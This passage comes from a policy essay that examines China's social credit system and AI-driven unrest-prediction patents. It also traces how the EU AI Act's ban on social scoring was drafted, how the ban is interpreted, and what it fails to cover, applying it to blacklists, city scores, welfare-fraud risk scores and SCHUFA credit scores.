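Patents go much further than any of these uses. In February 2026 the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, described a series of patents for AI that predicts unrest. The Fujian Police Academy proposed a system that would use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn police of a gathering crowd. A law university in Chongqing designed a system for monitoring petitioners, people who seek redress from the authorities. It would use cameras and noise sensors to detect heightened emotion where petitioners meet officials. It would also rate people as high risk if, for example, they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had lacked steady work for over a year, or had not left home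 for seven days.

The Chongqing design resembles the popular idea of social credit more closely than any actual social credit scheme does. But a patent describes what an inventor would like to build, and the China Media Project says it is not yet clear whether all these systems will be fully deployed. Hong Kong's "AI City Brain", announced in September 2026, is also still a plan. It would analyse data from across the government in real time. A senior Hong Kong official said it was not meant for surveillance of individuals, though its proposed components include a police-led platform for major incidents.

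### Could social credit still become an AI system?

Defenders of the dystopia argument can accept all of this and reply that critics are judging an unfinished system. Chen and colleagues make the most careful case of this kind. In 2018 they wrote that the system used no AI, real-time data or automated decisions, and they corrected foreign reports that claimed otherwise. But they were worried about where it was heading. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI development called for combining blockchain and AI "to establish a new type of social credit system". The government had access to more personal data than any other government, few laws restrained its use of that data, and the Chinese public had offered little resistance. They therefore predicted a more sweeping version, with facial recognition and predictive policing.

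Joint punishment makes this prediction more plausible. Once agencies have agreed to restrict anyone on a list, they will do so whether a judge or an algorithm added the name. Officials can also interpret "trust" broadly. Chen and colleagues note that officials had already counted spreading rumours online and turning down a university place as breaches of trust.

The usual reply is that Beijing has moved away from the integrated system Chen and colleagues predicted. Since 2019 it has stopped cities from punishing people for low scores, issued catalogues of permitted records and penalties, and kept technology companies' behavioural data out of the official system. MERICS expected decisions to remain manual because the authorities seemed well aware of the dangers of automating them. Eight years after the prediction, the integrated system has not appeared.

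I would put less weight on these limits than on the record so far.

The government can lift the restrictions it imposed, and its 2025 action plan calls for gradually bringing AI into public services. Poor data is also less of an obstacle than in 2021, because language models can read spreadsheets posted as images.

Lin Jianxing's 2026 study points to another gap. Beijing's limits mostly concern formal penalties, but the ratings that worry Lin can affect people without seeming to touch their legal rights, so a rating that only moves someone down a queue could fall outside the limits. According to IANS, Lin also warned that poor data or a badly designed model could make such ratings inaccurate and unfair.

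The trajectory argument is therefore a good reason to watch how Chinese agencies use AI ratings, but it cannot support the first conclusion, which is about what already exists.

### The harm in confusing the two

Daum argues that treating social credit as a stand-in for all Chinese surveillance is harmful because it draws attention away from Xinjiang and hides the real reasons to worry about social credit. If the system mainly enforces laws, a law that restricts speech is a problem whether officials enforce it with a blacklist or a fine. Daum does not measure how much attention is diverted, and the two subjects have not always competed for it. Szwajnoch recalls analysts who listed social credit beside Xinjiang's camera systems. Their readers learned about Xinjiang, but the pairing made a debtors' list and a system for selecting detainees look like parts of the same project.

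Daum is also concerned that people in democracies who treat an imaginary China as the extreme case may find anything less invasive acceptable, and may overlook how their own governments and companies use personal data. A watch list and a checkpoint were enough to keep Alim out of the shopping mall, but police checks of this kind, which don't score anyone, can look mild compared with an imagined algorithm that watches and rates every citizen.

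## The European Union's ban on social scoring

The second conclusion of the dystopia argument is that democracies must ban systems like China's before something similar develops at home. People most often connect this idea with the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) of the Act has prohibited social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the rating involves AI and leads to certain kinds of harmful treatment. It would stop very little of what China's system does, but it could affect how European welfare offices and lenders already score people.

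### How China entered the debate

The Act never names China, so China's influence on the ban is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The first evidence is the wording of the European Commission's April 2021 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. It would have banned AI systems that "public authorities" use, or that others use on their behalf, to rate people's "trustworthiness". Both terms fit the popular picture of Chinese social credit, in which the state scores people. Trustworthiness is also one of the two meanings of *xinyong*.

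Press reports at the time widely linked the ban to China. A European Parliament study of biometric recognition and behavioural detection mentioned China's "social credit score system" in discussing the risks of mass surveillance. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU lawmakers on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, cited China as a worrying example and asked for a stronger ban.

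The most direct evidence is a June 2023 statement by Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner for the internal market, quoted by the Brussels legal scholar Nathan Genicot in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025). Breton gave social scoring as an example of risky AI. "China uses it to control individuals," he said, adding that the Commission proposed to ban it in Europe. The statement came two years after the draft, so it shows how the Commission explained the ban to the public and only indirectly what the drafters had in mind. Genicot also writes that China announced a plan in 2014 to rate every citizen, although he adds that the reality is more nuanced. The Planning Outline contains no such plan, so the first premise appears even in careful legal scholarship.

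Europeans worried about scoring long before they heard of social credit. In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, a system that used certificates from children's medical check-ups and details such as the parents' occupation to identify children at risk. Children labelled at risk could face compulsory referral to special education, and those from the poorest families were labelled most often. According to Genicot, criticism of GAMIN played a decisive part in a 1978 French law against decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, descends from that rule.

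### From the draft to the final text

Lawmakers kept the draft's two tests of harmful treatment almost word for word, but changed much of the rest:

| | Draft of April 2021 | Final Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not do the scoring | Public authorities, or others on their behalf | Anyone, public or private |
| What the AI system rates | The "trustworthiness" of people | People or groups, in any respect |
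| Which characteristics count | Known or predicted | Known, inferred or predicted |
| What the explanatory recital covers | Scoring "for general purpose" | Scoring in general, except lawful evaluation for a specific purpose |

The words "public authorities" and "trustworthiness" were dropped from the ban after the EU's data protection authorities recommended extending it to companies, which also score people. The Council, where national governments sit, agreed in November 2022, and the Parliament followed in spring 2023. This documented explanation is simpler than reading the change as a tacit admission that the Chinese system Europeans feared did not exist, for which there is no direct evidence.

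Dropping "trustworthiness", however, left a definition that covers nearly any score. Only the judgement of someone's moral character had distinguished a social score from other scores.

### What the ban requires

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the final text. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. For the ban to apply, all of these conditions must hold:

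1. **An AI system.** Someone sells, puts into service or uses one. The Act's definition leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people.
2. **Evaluation over time.** The system rates or classifies people using data that spans a period. A single rating from one setting is not enough, and scores for companies are generally outside the ban.
3. **Social behaviour or personal characteristics.** Behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Characteristics include income, health, address and type of car.
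4. **A score that matters.** It can be a number, a ranking or a label. It need not be the only cause of the treatment, but the AI's output must play "a sufficiently important role".
5. **Harmful treatment.** The person is treated worse either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

Genicot finds it hard to imagine an AI-based score of an individual that would not meet the third condition. In practice, then, most disputes will be about whether the system counts as AI and whether the treatment is harmful in one of the two ways.

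Even picking someone out for an extra inspection counts as unfavourable treatment under the ban. The European Commission adds that rewarding some people may count too, because it leaves everyone else worse off by comparison.

The exception for lawful evaluation does not help scorers much, because it is nearly circular. It exempts scoring that is lawful, but scorers need to know whether their scoring is lawful. The guidelines repeatedly leave that to case-by-case assessment. If an authority investigates, those who supply or use the system must show that their data and their treatment of people are justified.

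One example in the guidelines nearly summarizes the dystopia argument. It describes a government that uses AI to rate citizens on their social interactions, online activities, purchases and punctuality in paying bills. People with low scores pay more for loans and have trouble travelling, renting flats and finding jobs. The example names no country, but it makes clear that the ban covers the system people imagine China has.

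### Four systems under the test

This article would not prohibit a European court from running a blacklist like the one kept by China's courts. Judges would decide whom to list and airlines would look up names in a database, so the list would not meet the ban's first condition. The other conditions would matter only if the court gave AI a larger role, for example by having a system estimate how likely each debtor was to be hiding assets and listing those with the highest scores.

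The guidelines have no example of a debtor list, so the outcome would be uncertain. A flight ban has some connection with the debt. Joint punishment is more likely to be prohibited because it uses one agency's finding in another agency's field, which the "unrelated context" test addresses. An exit ban over a debt of less than $100, like the one in Wuhan, would probably be disproportionate.

A city score like Rongcheng's looks like the clearest target of the ban. The European Commission describes a municipality that uses AI to rate residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores, whose failings include volunteering too little, returning library books late and putting rubbish out on the wrong day. The drafters very probably had Chinese cities, or at least reports about them, in mind.

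The ban would not apply to a city that used a fixed table of points, such as five off for a traffic ticket, however intrusive the table was, because simple arithmetic is not AI. If an AI system set the scores, withdrawing public benefits for small lapses would almost certainly be illegal. Rewards are harder to judge. The guidelines allow an online shop to give its best customers faster refunds, because other customers keep the standard service. Letting people with high scores hire a bicycle without a deposit resembles that case. Giving them a discount on winter heating is more doubtful, since heating is a necessity.

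The ban applies most clearly to welfare-fraud risk scores. One example in the European Commission's guidelines, modelled on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, describes a tax authority that uses AI to profile parents by low income, dual nationality and social behaviour. It sorts suspects into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". Many then lose their benefit, have to repay what they received and cannot use the normal debt repayment arrangements. The Commission considers that such a system meets both tests of harm.

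A welfare agency may still use AI to estimate the risk of fraud from data that is relevant to the benefit and lawfully collected. Whether a score is legal can therefore depend on which variables it uses. Household income is relevant to a means-tested benefit, while a spouse's nationality or someone's behaviour on social media is not. A recent change of address is harder to classify because it may affect who counts as part of the household, but poor tenants also move often.

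Other laws had already stopped several European systems of this kind. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a government system for calculating risk, was unlawful. Poland abandoned a scheme for profiling unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes another case, a Dutch tax office register of fraud signals that the country's data protection authority found had no legal basis. These cases support the assumption that harmful scoring can become established in a democracy. They also show that a democracy can end it without a special ban, though officials had already used the systems by then.

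SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, sells lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused her a loan, one applicant asked SCHUFA about her data. It told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a business secret. She sued under the GDPR. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. According to the German court, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

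That ruling did not concern the AI Act, whose ban does not cover an ordinary credit score based on income, expenses and debts. If AI produces the score, the Act classifies the system as "high-risk" and permits it subject to requirements such as human oversight. However, Genicot argues that the same score could become a prohibited social score if used for another purpose. Landlords, employers and car insurers consult credit scores in the United States, Canada and Britain, but an EU employer who chose staff using an AI-based credit score might break the law. A lender could also violate the ban by including unrelated data in the score, such as activity on social networks.

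By this reasoning, the early version of Sesame Credit, which used shopping data to grant perks such as deposit-free hotel rooms, would have been at greater risk of falling under the ban than SCHUFA. The Chinese system closest to what the EU prohibits may therefore be a company's loyalty programme, if its undisclosed formula counted as AI.

### Does the ban have a real target?

Brussee, the MERICS analyst, said that the EU was "essentially banning thin air". This is right about the original target, because no Chinese agency runs the AI score that the guidelines describe. But the final text is much wider than that imagined target, so it affects people who want to use AI for scoring. This weakens the defence that a law may forbid something before anyone builds it, and that a ban does little harm if nobody wants to do the forbidden thing.

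In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI which states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Germany and Italy had proposed the language on social scoring with China in mind, yet China supported the recommendation, probably because it does not regard its own system as social scoring. That position is defensible for the blacklists, but the police platform in Xinjiang is much harder to reconcile with the clause on mass surveillance. China's support for the recommendation, which is not binding, is therefore poor evidence of what the country does.

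Genicot thinks the ban has a target in Europe, where banks, insurers, employers and public agencies already score people, often without their knowledge. The GDPR restricts automated decisions but allows them when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. The social scoring ban has no such exceptions, so a person harmed by an AI score could use it to challenge practices not associated with China.

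The wording allows this reading, though Genicot accepts that courts may not adopt it. The guidelines match his view on some points, such as the causal link between score and treatment. This is not independent support, because he sent a draft of his article to the Commission team writing the guidelines, and the guidelines reproduced some of its statements.

There is also a good case for reading the ban narrowly. Societies use scores to allocate scarce things they do not want to sell to the highest bidder, as hospitals did with ventilators during the pandemic. Without a score, an official still has to choose, and may be less consistent and harder to check. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors found that an algorithm could predict better than judges which defendants would be risky to release on bail. A broad ban could also catch harmless practices, such as a ride-hailing company offering its best-rated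 drivers the most lucrative trips, which leaves other drivers with worse ones.

A narrow reading of the ban would leave more to ordinary regulation, for which China's credit repair and national catalogues of permitted records and penalties offer a usable model. The catalogues set out in advance what is allowed, whereas the EU's test often settles this only after a dispute. But a catalogue can include unfair penalties, and China's still allows joint punishment. For loans, an EU directive already does something similar by limiting credit checks to relevant financial information and forbidding lenders to take data from social networks. An equivalent list for welfare fraud would settle whether many of the doubtful variables are allowed, and the ban could be kept for the worst cases.

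Predictive accuracy, which the case for scoring relies on, does not determine which personal information a score should be allowed to use. A society can decide that no lender should use a person's nationality or sexual orientation, even though these might help to predict default.

Human Rights Watch made the opposite complaint in 2021, that the draft ban was too weak to protect people who depend on welfare. The draft's wording supports this criticism. It covered only ratings of trustworthiness, and its recital referred to scoring for general purposes, so an agency could have argued that it was only estimating the risk of fraud in one programme. The final text removes that defence, and the guidelines use welfare agencies as examples of illegal scoring. The ban still doesn't cover a crude points table without AI, which can cut off a family's income just as effectively.

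The ban has a larger gap in policing. The European Commission accepts that police may use AI to score people with data from many parts of their lives, if the data is relevant to fighting crime and the treatment is justified. The platform in Xinjiang would probably fail that condition, since it flags people for lawful behaviour. Another ban, Article 5(1)(d), forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality. But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security, and a government that built such a platform would very likely describe it that way. The European ban might therefore not cover the system that best supports the dystopia argument's first conclusion.

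Few cases, if any, have tested the ban so far. National authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, but a later analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no one had announced any enforcement action over social scoring. The court rulings on SCHUFA and the Dutch systems all rest on other laws.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. Its explanation of the changes to Article 5 deals with AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and does not mention social scoring. The two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados.
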